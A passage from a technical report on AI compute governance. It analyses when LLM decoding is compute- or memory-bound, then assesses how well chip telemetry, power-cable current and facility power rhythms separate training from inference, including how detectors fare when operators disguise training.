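A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory, so the batches for contexts up to 1,024 tokens would fit. The average context is roughly the prompt length plus half the output length. A job that turns 110-token instructions into 800-token stories averages about 510 tokens and could be compute-bound. A job that summarizes long reports would be memory-bound, because the KV cache keeps the intensity below 60 at 8,192 tokens. Most chatbot traffic is probably memory-bound too, since the average request in Nixon and colleagues' data had about 5,850 input tokens.

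Even at the ridge point, the chips don't run at full speed, because they read the caches and multiply by the weights at different times. How To Scale Your Model therefore estimates the time for a pass by adding the times for these two steps. For 450 sequences of 512 tokens on eight H100s, this gives 2.8 milliseconds for the caches and 8.0 for the weights. Compute and bandwidth utilization would both be about 75%. Most training runs have much lower compute utilization, so that measure alone would be misleading here.

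The guide also tests the crossover for weight multiplications on TPUs, using a small model with two large matrices per layer. The time per layer hardly changed up to a batch of about 240, the chip's ridge point, and then grew in proportion to the batch. The test left out attention, which keeps long-context decode memory-bound.

### Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches

Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which need larger batches to reuse each weight as often. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts and send each token to eight of them. An average expert therefore receives 1/32 of the tokens in a batch, so the batch must be 32 times as large for the same weight reuse, or about 9,440 tokens per pass instead of 295.

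The real requirement is somewhat higher. DeepSeek-V3's expert matrices are only 7,168 by 2,048, so reading the inputs and writing the results adds noticeably to memory traffic. Each expert needs about 362 tokens, which requires a batch of about 11,600. Using 8 bits for both the weights and the arithmetic doesn't reduce the requirement.

If a model spreads its tokens evenly and at random across experts, adding sequences to a small batch raises arithmetic intensity very little, because the new tokens mostly activate experts that weren't already in use, and the chip then has to read those too. For a 16-bit model, the intensity of the expert multiplications is close to the number of tokens per expert.

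| Batch size | Share of experts read | Tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 64 | 87% | 2.3 |
| 512 | 100% | 16 |
| 11,600 | 100% | 362 |

Going from 1 sequence to 64 raises the intensity of these multiplications about 64-fold in a dense model, but only doubles it here. The blog post *MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads* (mohakchugh.is-a.dev) gives a milder case from research at ByteDance. Mixtral 8x22B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. On an 80 GB A100, a batch of 156 would be enough for a dense model, but it gives each Mixtral expert only 39 tokens, so the feed-forward layers run at 25% of peak.

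Operators solve this with wide expert parallelism, which pools tokens from many chips, as training software does. Each chip holds only a few experts but still computes attention for its own group of sequences.

DeepSeek spreads decode over 18 servers with 144 GPUs, according to its own overview of its service, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud republished. It keeps second copies of 32 busy experts, so each layer has 288 expert copies, or two per GPU. If every GPU decodes B sequences, each copy receives an average of 8 × 144 × B ÷ 288 = 4B tokens. About 90 sequences per GPU are therefore enough to give each copy an average of 362 tokens. The whole service needs about 13,000 sequences in progress at once, which a popular chatbot may have but a small company probably doesn't.

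The network can become the limit before arithmetic or memory does. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) finds that any of the three can be the limit, depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and the speed of the links between them.

This way of serving models has spread beyond DeepSeek. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens per second for every eight chips. The developers of the serving program vLLM (2025) reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in December, and described DeepSeek-style serving, with separate chips for prefill and decode, as still the state of the art for high performance.

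### Multi-head latent attention

Larger batches don't help with attention, so DeepSeek changed the attention design. In multi-head latent attention, the cache holds one short list of numbers per token, called the latent, instead of separate keys and values for each head. All the query heads use the same latent as both key and value.

Serving software usually rearranges the multiplications to avoid expanding the latent into full keys and values on every pass, which would take a lot of arithmetic for each cached token. It applies the expansion matrix to the new token's query once, then compares the transformed query directly with all the latents. The result is mathematically the same.

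Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, work out the intensity from DeepSeek-V3's dimensions. The model has 128 query heads, and in each layer it stores a latent of 512 numbers plus 64 numbers for the token's position. For every cached token, one layer then requires:

- 2 × 576 = 1,152 FLOPs per head to compare the query with the latent and the position numbers
- 2 × 512 = 1,024 FLOPs per head to add the latent to the weighted total
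- 128 × (1,152 + 1,024) = 278,528 FLOPs for all the heads
- 576 × 2 = 1,152 bytes of reading at 16 bits

For each cached token, each layer of DeepSeek-V3 does 278,528 FLOPs and reads 1,152 bytes, or about 242 FLOPs per byte. Each layer of Llama 3 70B does 32,768 FLOPs and reads 4,096 bytes, or 8 FLOPs per byte. DeepSeek-V3 therefore reads less than a third as much data and does 8.5 times the arithmetic. Its design reduces memory traffic partly by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

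Zadouri and colleagues show that the intensity is roughly twice the number of query heads, so a verifier needs to know the head count as well as the name of the design. A version with 64 heads has an intensity of about 121. GLM-4.7-Flash, a 2026 model, has the same latent size but only 20 heads. Its intensity is about 38, so its attention is clearly memory-bound on an H100.

With 128 heads, attention is close to the ridge point, and sources disagree about which side it is on. Meng and Pan place it just below the ridge point of 295 for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025) calls it compute-bound. DeepSeek found that the chip's clock slowed under this load, which cut the practical peak to about 865 TFLOP/s and the ridge point to 258. DeepSeek also rounded the intensity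 up to 256.

Meng and Pan's measurements help to settle this. They timed attention alone for 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, on an H800 and on an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory and a ridge point of 31. Their published speeds imply the following utilization, as a share of the nominal peaks:

| Chip and arrangement | New tokens per sequence | Intensity | Compute used | Bandwidth used |
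|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, all 128 heads | 1 | 242 | 60% | 74% |
| H800, all 128 heads | 2 | 484 | 63% | 38% |
| H800, 16 of the heads | 1 | 30 | 9% | 88% |
| H800, 16 of the heads | 2 | 60 | 18% | 87% |
| H20-3e, all 128 heads | 1 | 242 | 73% | 9% |

Processing two tokens per sequence raised throughput on the H800 by only 4%, compared with the about 22% expected if memory had been the main limit. This suggests that arithmetic was already close to being the limit with one token.

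On the H20-3e, attention used 73% of the chip's compute and 9% of its bandwidth, a pattern a verifier would expect from training.

Chips from other companies give similar results. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel for Huawei's Ascend 910 that reached up to 614 TFLOP/s, or 86.8% of the chip's peak. That peak and the chip's 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth give a ridge point of about 221, so latent attention with 128 heads is compute-bound on this chip even with one token at a time.

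#### The same model can also be memory-bound

In the rows for 16 heads, the operator divides the heads among eight chips. Each chip does only an eighth of the arithmetic but still reads the whole latent, because every head uses all of it, so the intensity falls from 242 to 30. DeepSeek avoids this in its own service by keeping all the heads together. Splitting the heads doesn't change the model or its results, but a verifier's counters would give very different readings.

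The weights can also keep an attention layer memory-bound. In *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, Geens and Verhelst (2025) count the 174 million weights of a latent attention layer as well as its cache. They find that decoding a single sequence stays memory-bound on all the commercial chips they compare, several of which are for phones and other small devices. With 16-bit weights and 8,192 tokens of context, the layer's intensity is about 7 for one sequence and about 177 for 64 sequences. Latent attention therefore needs large batches too, although its small cache makes them easier to fit in memory.

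Engineers aim for the ridge point of the chip they have, which sometimes means lowering the intensity instead of raising it. Latent attention's intensity of 242 is far above the ridge point of an H20-3e, so arithmetic limits its speed and some of the chip's memory bandwidth goes unused. Meng and Pan converted a DeepSeek model so that it could also run as grouped-query attention, with an intensity of 16. On eight H20-3e chips, this raised output by 22–35% with the same batch sizes. The converted model kept almost the same average score on eight tests, although it became noticeably worse at predicting text.

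#### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reads only the cached tokens that seem most relevant. This reduces both arithmetic and memory reads, so the intensity of attention itself need not change much. The intensity of the whole pass rises more, because the cache makes up a smaller share of its memory traffic. Ribar and colleagues cut the data that attention reads by up to eight times with little loss of accuracy, in models of up to 13 billion weights. If Llama 3 70B allowed the same saving at 8,192 tokens, its intensity ceiling would rise from 60 to about 425. But the complete cache would still have to fit in memory, which would limit a server with eight H100s to 186 sequences and an intensity of about 131.

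DeepSeek's V3.2 model combines sparse attention with latent attention and reads 2,048 selected tokens per pass. DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025) explains that most of the cache is now in 8 bits, which reduces it to 656 bytes per token in each layer. The arithmetic is still in 16 bits, so the intensity of attention rises to about 425 FLOP per byte, above the H800's ridge point.

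Converting cached tokens from 8 bits to 16 then became the bottleneck. It took about 50 clock cycles per token, compared with 34 for the matrix arithmetic. DeepSeek had pairs of compute units share the conversion, and speed rose from 250 to 410 TFLOP/s. Before that change, the tensor cores were idle much of the time even though memory wasn't the limit, so a verifier would have been wrong to treat low tensor activity as proof of memory-bound work.

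### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per sequence in a pass, by guessing ahead:

1. A cheap method drafts the next few tokens, typically between 2 and 10. It might be a much smaller model.
2. The main model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass, as it would in prefill, and calculates what it would have written at each position.
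3. The software accepts the drafted tokens up to the first mistake, replaces that token with the main model's choice, and throws away the rest. If there are no mistakes, it also gets one extra token from the same pass.

The main model checks every token, so the quality of the output doesn't suffer. Bad guesses only cost time.

Multi-token prediction can produce the drafts without a separate draft model. Developers train the main model with an extra part that predicts a token further ahead. DeepSeek-V3 has one such part, and Meng and Pan treat two tokens per pass as its default. In Tiwari and colleagues' method, the model drafts with 4-bit copies of its own weights and cache. More than 90% of the drafted tokens were correct, and the model generated text up to about 2.5 times as fast.

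#### How checking several tokens raises the intensity

Suppose the main model processes k tokens per sequence in each pass. It reads the weights and the caches once, as before, but does k times the arithmetic. Weight reuse therefore rises by a factor of about k, and so does the intensity of attention, because k queries share each read of the cache. For a dense model, the formula for a whole pass becomes

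intensity = k(N + gC) ÷ (N/B + C)

With 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, Llama 3 70B has an intensity of 33 in ordinary decode. The intensity would be about 133 at k = 4 and 298 at k = 9, which means checking eight drafted tokens and generating one more. The second figure is just past the H100's ridge point. The draft model's passes would lower the average somewhat, since it usually generates one token at a time.

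Some of this arithmetic produces nothing. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being right, a pass that checks four of them produces on average

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

but does the arithmetic for five. A verifier who estimated FLOPs from the number of tokens sent to users would get about two-thirds of the real figure for the main model. Acceptance also depends on the task. In Ha and Kim's tests of two small models, it ranged from 78% to 97%. At the lowest rate, for translation, the standard method with eight drafted tokens was only 6% faster than ordinary decoding.

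He and colleagues plotted OPT-30B, an older dense model, on the roofline of an A100 with a ridge point of about 161. They varied the batch from 4 to 128 sequences and checked eight tokens per sequence. The weight multiplications were memory-bound with up to 16 sequences and compute-bound above 32. These thresholds apply only to speculative decoding, because each sequence contributed eight tokens and 32 sequences therefore meant 256 tokens. Ordinary decoding, which processes one token per sequence, would need at least 161 sequences to cross the same ridge point.

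They also fixed the batch at 32 and varied the number of tokens checked per sequence from two to eight. The weight multiplications became compute-bound with more than six tokens, while attention always stayed memory-bound. With four sequences and eight tokens checked in each, the intensity was 31.7 for the weights and 7.0 for attention, close to the 32 and 8 that the simple theory predicts.

With latent attention, two tokens per pass are enough to raise the intensity well above the H800's ridge point, from 242 to 484. The measurements in the previous table show that attention gains almost nothing from this, but the rest of the model may still benefit because the expert weights are also used for twice as many tokens.

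#### Limits on how far operators will go

Drafted tokens are useful mainly while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. *The economics of speculative decoding* explains that in a dense model they add almost no time until decode reaches the ridge point. Beyond that, every wrong guess takes time away from useful work. An operator therefore has reason to push decode up to the ridge point but not much further. He et al. note that some systems adjust the number of drafted tokens as they run, checking more when the batch is small. A period with few users, which would otherwise show very low intensity, may then look similar to a busy one.

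Mixture-of-experts models gain less from speculative decoding at small batch sizes, because each drafted token is routed to its own experts. *The economics of speculative decoding* calls this an "expert tax". If a DeepSeek-V3 layer processes four tokens for a single user and chooses experts at random, it reads about 30 experts instead of 8. Each expert still processes only about one token, so the intensity of the expert multiplications barely rises. Once the batch is large enough to use all the experts anyway, the tax disappears and weight reuse again rises in proportion to k.

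### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and revises the whole block over several passes, instead of writing one token at a time. Each pass therefore resembles a short prefill. With blocks of 32 tokens, ten sequences give the chip 320 tokens per pass, more than the 309 that the large Llama matrix needs on an H100. Attention's intensity also rises, because 32 queries share each read of the earlier text. With Llama 3 70B's arrangement of heads, it would be about 256.

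If the model needs eight passes to finish a block, it processes every output token eight times. This kind of inference uses more arithmetic per token than ordinary decode and can be compute-bound with only a few users.

### Which combinations make decode compute-bound

The table compares the intensity ceilings of Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 for an unlimited batch, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and caches:

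| Tokens of context | Llama 3 70B, 1 token per pass | Llama 3 70B, 4 tokens per pass | DeepSeek-V3, 1 token per pass | DeepSeek-V3, 2 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 842 | 3,370 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 2,048 | 217 | 866 | 756 | 1,512 |
| 8,192 | 60 | 241 | 370 | 741 |
| 32,768 | 21 | 84 | 274 | 548 |
| 131,072 | 11 | 45 | 250 | 500 |

Llama's maximum arithmetic intensity falls towards 8 as the context grows, while DeepSeek-V3's never falls below 242. With two tokens per pass, DeepSeek-V3 can be compute-bound on an H100 at any context length.

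Real batches stay below these ceilings, but DeepSeek-V3 can get close to the ridge point with a realistic one. Suppose each of 144 H800s is decoding 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. On every pass, a chip reads about 19 GB of 8-bit weights and 37 GB of cache and does about 18 trillion FLOPs, for an average intensity of about 330 FLOPs per byte. The memory traffic takes 16.6 milliseconds, and the arithmetic, partly in 8 bits and partly in 16, takes 13.8. With two tokens per sequence on each pass, the arithmetic would take 27.6 milliseconds and the chip would be compute-bound.

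LMSYS' results suggest that real systems achieve at least part of the possible increase in arithmetic intensity. Each H100 generated about 2,800 tokens per second from prompts of 2,000 tokens. Given the computation DeepSeek-V3 needs per token, that is roughly 300 TFLOP/s, compared with 368 TFLOP/s per H100 in Megatron Core's benchmark for training the same model. By the roofline rule, reaching 300 TFLOP/s requires an intensity of at least 90, far above the single-digit intensities of ordinary attention.

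On an H100, decode is therefore compute-bound, or close to it, in these cases:

- a dense model with at most about 1,000 tokens of context and several hundred sequences in the batch
- a dense model with around 2,000 tokens of context, several hundred sequences and at least two tokens per pass
- latent attention with 128 heads kept together, and enough sequences across the service to fill the experts, especially with two tokens per pass
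- diffusion models that revise large blocks, even with few users

It remains memory-bound in these:

- ordinary decoding for one user or a few users, whatever the attention design
- grouped-query attention with long contexts, unless the model checks many tokens at once (at 8,192 tokens, Llama 3 70B on eight H100s would need to process at least seven per sequence)
- mixture-of-experts models with small batches, even with a few drafted tokens
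- latent attention with its heads divided among eight chips, at one or two tokens per pass

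## How well the cue separates training from inference in tests

Rahman and Tajdari tested the cue directly by comparing the arithmetic intensity of training runs on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 94 GB of memory, with that of 286 configurations of other AI work. Of these 286, 101 (35.3%) fell inside the training range. They concluded that a fixed rule based on the roofline isn't enough to detect training, and built a classifier that also uses changes in a chip's activity over time.

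### Which inference fell inside the training range

The 286 configurations cover six kinds of work:

| Work | Models | Configurations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | GPT-2, three sizes | 115 | Almost the same intensity at 32 bits |
| Image classification with convolutional networks | ResNet, four sizes | 95 | Enters the range as the batch grows |
| Decode | GPT-2, two sizes | 30 | Stays memory-bound |
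| Image classification with vision transformers | ViT, three sizes | 19 | Enters the range with a single image |
| Inference at other precisions | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | 18 | Overlaps the range |
| A training step's forward pass alone | ResNet-50 | 9 | The most similar computation to training |

The theory predicts this, but Rahman and Tajdari don't report overlaps separately for each kind of work. Even if none of the 30 decode configurations overlapped with the training range, only 39% of the others did. The rest were probably outside it because many used small batches or short prompts.

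The 35.3% counts settings on Rahman and Tajdari's list, not hours of chip time, and they deliberately looked for corner cases. It therefore doesn't estimate how often a verifier would raise a false alarm in a real data centre. Only about a tenth of the settings were decode. If a data centre's chips spent 80% of their time on memory-bound decode and 39% of the remaining work overlapped with training, the false-alarm rate would be about 8%. In the earlier example of an operator with separate chips for prefill and decode, and no cached prompts, the rate would be 57%.

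The models were also small, with fewer than a billion weights in the largest GPT-2 tested, and partly used 32-bit arithmetic. Intensity depends on precision, so the exact range wouldn't carry over to a large model running at 16 or 8 bits, but the overlap between prefill and training should.

### How many flags would be correct

With a false-alarm rate of 35%, a smaller share of flags is correct when fewer chips are training. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 chips, of which 100 are training, and flags every chip inside the training range. If this catches 95% of the training chips and flags 35% of the rest, the verifier gets 95 correct flags and 315 false ones, so only 23% of its flags are correct.

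The flags still contain some information. Before the test, the odds that a chip was training were 1 to 9. A flag multiplies these odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.7. The absence of a flag divides them by 0.65 ÷ 0.05, or 13. Only 5 of the 590 chips without a flag would be training, so the verifier learns much more from a low intensity than from a high one.

That depends on the example's assumption that 95% of training chips are caught. The sweep measured how often other work resembles training, not how often training falls outside its usual range. The assumption would fail for a reinforcement learning run whose chips spend most of their time on decode.

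The share of correct flags also depends on how common training is. The following figures keep the assumption that the test catches 95% of training chips:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags if 10% of chips are training | Correct flags if 1% are training |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 23% | 3% |
| 8% | 57% | 11% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% |

The 1% column may be more realistic under an agreement that bans most training. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about half of inspections would then be of honest operators.

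### Patterns over time in a chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses only the nine basic readings mentioned earlier, such as power and memory use. They collected these readings in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop chips to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Almost half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else.

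They cut each run into windows and calculated 166 features for each window. Many are averages and ranges. Others describe changes over time, such as how regularly power rises and falls, how similar a signal is to itself a few seconds earlier, and whether memory use is still growing. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window.

For practical use they split the decision into two stages:

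1. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI at all.
2. The second stage decides between training and inference, without the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. It uses the shape and rhythm of the signals.

They removed the levels because a classifier might otherwise learn that a certain wattage means training on one chip. That rule would fail on other chips, and the wattage would be easy to imitate. Absolute power is also a poor guide to how much computation a chip did. For an A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power record couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.

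With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate, correctly flagging 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. These results appear to come from a single classifier using all 166 features, so they don't measure how well the patterns over time would work without the levels.

About 97% of the flags were correct, partly because more than half of the windows in the data were training. With the same error rates, the share of correct flags would fall to 78% if 10% of chips were training and to 25% if 1% were. A chip that never trains would get about 88 false flags a day from 2,880 separate windows. A verifier could wait for several flags in a row, but that would help little if most errors came from a few kinds of inference that look like training all day.

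When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%, though the training data probably included many of the same workloads run on other chips. When they held out whole workloads instead, accuracy averaged 97.6%, excluding disguised training.

The main weakness is the choice of workloads. The inference runs didn't include serving many users at once, which large AI data centres normally do and which can bring decode close to the ridge point. The listed training categories don't include reinforcement learning. The experiments also used at most eight GPUs in one server.

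### The current in one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor outside the operator's software, a probe clamped around the power cable of one H200 (a newer relative of the H100). The probe measured the current ten million times a second, and each recording lasted five seconds.

The main set has 930 recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 kinds of non-AI work. A two-stage random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work using 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute strength of the signal. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

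The clearest sign of training was the memory-bound optimizer update, when the current briefly dropped and its frequency pattern changed. This short phase was therefore more useful for identifying training than training's high arithmetic intensity.

High intensity could hardly have helped distinguish training from inference in this experiment. The inference recordings consisted of forward passes like those in prefill, with no decoding, and used the same batch size as the training recordings. For most of the models, each pass processed 4,096 tokens, enough to make both a forward pass and a full training step compute-bound on an H200. A verifier using a roofline threshold would therefore have flagged nearly every recording. The classifier instead used changes within each recording to distinguish the two.

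The same choice limits what we can conclude from the 97% about an ordinary chatbot service, which also involves decode. The small batches also made the optimizer update unusually prominent. In a large pretraining run, the drop in current would take up a much smaller share of each step.

A five-second recording might also miss the update. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. If updates were 20 seconds apart, about three-quarters of five-second recordings would contain no complete update. The verifier would have to record longer or find another sign of training.

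The sampling rate is less of a problem. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings, accuracy was still about 95%. Almost all the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 Hz.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a smaller test that also used patterns in one GPU's power draw. A check based only on training runs of Llama models rated Qwen training as similar, and inference and ResNet-50 training as less similar. Training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell close to the boundary. A verifier may find it easier to recognize the kind of training it has recorded than training in general.

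#### Prefill still causes false alarms

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded decode and prefill separately on an H200 and applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One had been trained only on ordinary recordings, and the other also on recordings of disguised training. The second classifier flagged every window of prefill as training. The first flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed every window of one hidden training run.

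So a classifier that uses patterns over time can still confuse prefill with training, and making it more sensitive to disguised training may increase this confusion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because Kimpson used a different sampling rate and a model with only 168 million weights, far smaller than the models the classifiers had learned from. But a verifier would face similar differences whenever an operator changed its models or equipment.

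Kimpson proposes checking instead whether the chip is doing the work that its operator declared. The verifier first records examples of that work, in this case decode, prefill and idle time. A one-class model learns what these examples look like and flags anything unusual, without needing examples of training.

The cue flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including hidden training, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows recorded on a separate day. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about half an hour of that was not idle time.

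When Kimpson left prefill out of the examples, the model flagged all prefill. When Kimpson included it, the model flagged 1 window in 170, but the windows tested were among those it had learned from. A verifier would therefore need examples of everything an operator runs, which could be difficult to get from a company with many models and constantly changing traffic. The examples must also be genuine and come from several days. In a rougher check, a reference recorded in one session flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days.

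A flag in this system means only that the work differs from the declaration. Ordinary non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, so the verifier would still have to find out whether the undeclared work was training.

### The rhythm of training steps at the facility meter

Fitting a sensor to every chip would be laborious and intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a whole facility's power draw. In a large synchronous run, all the chips compute at about the same time and then exchange gradients. They draw less power while communicating than while computing, so the total rises and falls with every training step, typically about once a second.

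The test used simulated training and inference because facility measurements are hard to get. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues note in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) that large cloud companies rarely disclose them. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which describes computing phases that take up 55–80% of each cycle. The simulated inference has no steady rhythm, because requests join and leave the batch on every decode pass.

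A real training run doesn't keep perfect time. Hot chips and busy network links can slow it for seconds or hours, so a test for one fixed frequency may lose it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method for tracking faint, drifting signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. Calculate how much power variation each frame has at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
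3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest signal without jumping too far between frequencies.

The score for a path is

score = (total contrast − total steps between neighbouring frequencies) ÷ number of frames

where the contrast in a frame is the natural logarithm of the power variation at the chosen frequency divided by the median across the band. Training gives a high score because one path can follow the rhythm as it drifts. Inference also has random peaks, but a path that jumps between them loses a point for every frequency step.

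With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% when the typical drift was 0.4 cycles per second. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to 32%, because it smooths out a one-second rhythm.

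#### How far the simulation can be trusted

There is some evidence of the rhythm outside simulations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a US electricity company, which showed a regular rhythm of about 0.4 cycles per second from AI training. People had first mistaken it for a grid stability problem. That frequency is inside the band that Kimpson and colleagues searched, but training steps lasting tens of seconds would repeat too slowly to fall in the band. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

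The model of inference has less support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from published descriptions of serving software and chose the strength of its fluctuations without checking them against measured traces. The detection rate therefore applies to training that replaces inference as they modeled it. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on the same model, so a real verifier would have to reset the threshold using power records known to contain no training.

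Inference with a regular rhythm would be especially hard to tell from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a service whose load rose and fell 0.9 times a second, and three classifiers built from rhythm and waveform features flagged every trace as training. They also flagged every trace of a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Prefill on dedicated chips, or a large batch of test questions, might develop such a rhythm. These jobs are also the most likely to have the same arithmetic intensity as training, so combining arithmetic intensity with rhythm wouldn't necessarily remove the false alarms.

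Operators could also remove the rhythm for ordinary engineering reasons, because large power swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that power-smoothing software completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test a perfectly smooth load. They also didn't test training without regular synchronous steps, such as the long generation phases of reinforcement learning.

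### Detection when operators disguise training

All three groups also tested training that an operator had altered to avoid detection. The first two rows of the table cover disguises the classifier hadn't been trained on. In the other two, the operator knew how the detector worked.

| Test | Types of disguise | Detection of the hardest | Detection of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 20 | 43% | 59–100% |
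| Gargiulo and Kulp, power cable | 4 | 48–88% | at least 99% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes of simulated facility power | 8 | 27% | at least 76% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, one simulated day, hardest type only | 1 | 87% | – |

In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, the operator had studied the inner workings of an earlier classifier. Most other disguises were much less effective, and the classifier detected 15 of the 20 types at least 90% of the time. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The low detection rates therefore apply mainly before the verifier finds out about a new method, but a government could keep its method secret for the length of a training run.

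Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a separate check for the optimizer update. They set the check's threshold so that it added no false alarms in their recordings, but it did add some when they set the threshold on one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

Observing a run for longer helps when each window contains at least a little evidence. For the simulated day, Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from successive five-minute windows and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. This caught 44% of the hardest runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining runs looked so much like the normal background that watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

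Disguising training also made it less efficient in most of these tests. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, disguise reduced training throughput by 28–69%, so the same number of training tokens would take about 1.4 to 3.2 times as long. The most effective disguises in the facility simulation didn't reduce throughput, but the model learned less from each token. When Kimpson and colleagues measured this with a model of 30 million weights, it needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same error. After they tuned the settings separately for normal and disguised training, the lower figure was still 81%. The loss of efficiency could be quite different for a frontier model, and an operator with spare chips might accept it.

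## Whether training must be compute-bound, and what the cue can still show

The detectors in these tests all looked for features that usually accompany training. How far a verifier can rely on such a feature depends on whether an operator could train without it. A necessary signature is a feature that every gradient-based training run must have. An incidental cue, such as a steady rhythm in a data centre's power draw, is one that training could do without. An operator can remove such a cue on purpose, or an ordinary software change can remove it by accident. High arithmetic intensity is an incidental cue, because it comes from the way operators choose to run training.

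### What every training run has to do

The argument for this has three premises:

1. Gradient-based training has to run a backward pass and update the weights.
2. Neither operation requires a high ratio of FLOPs to bytes.
3. Training usually has a high ratio because operators process many tokens for each read of the weights, which saves time and money.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the backward pass as a fundamental physical constraint, because it makes training on a given number of tokens use about three times as much total energy as inference on them. An operator can spread that energy over a longer period or train less, but can't avoid it. However, a chip that runs inference on three million tokens does about as much arithmetic as one that trains on one million, so the verifier would need a reliable token count to tell them apart this way.

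The draft treaty's definition of training also covers methods that don't use gradients. An evolutionary method, for example, makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the model, which takes only forward passes. Under this definition, training doesn't even require a backward pass.

The backward pass doesn't determine the ratio of FLOPs to bytes either. In a step on T tokens, each weight takes part in one forward and two backward matrix multiplications, each taking 2T FLOPs per weight. Two of them read the weight and the third writes its gradient, so at 16 bits each moves two bytes per weight. When T is small, there is little other traffic, and all three have an intensity of about T. With a single token, that is 1 FLOP per byte, the same as decoding for one user. The optimizer update, which inference never includes, lowers training's overall ratio because its intensity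 is about half a FLOP per byte at any batch size.

Learning also doesn't depend on large batches in each pass. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its sequences, so software can process the batch in small pieces, add up the gradients and get the same update apart from rounding. Engineers do this routinely when a batch doesn't fit in memory. The size of the pieces does affect the arithmetic intensity.

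A change in the weights is closer to a necessary sign of training, but it is harder to observe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes direct access to a chip's memory among the ways to check what the chip is doing. Even with that access, a change in the weights may only mean that the operator has loaded a new version of a permitted model. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update left a visible mark in the current even when it was surrounded by inference. Training requires this update, but the mark also depends on how the software carries it out.

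### Two cases that break the rule

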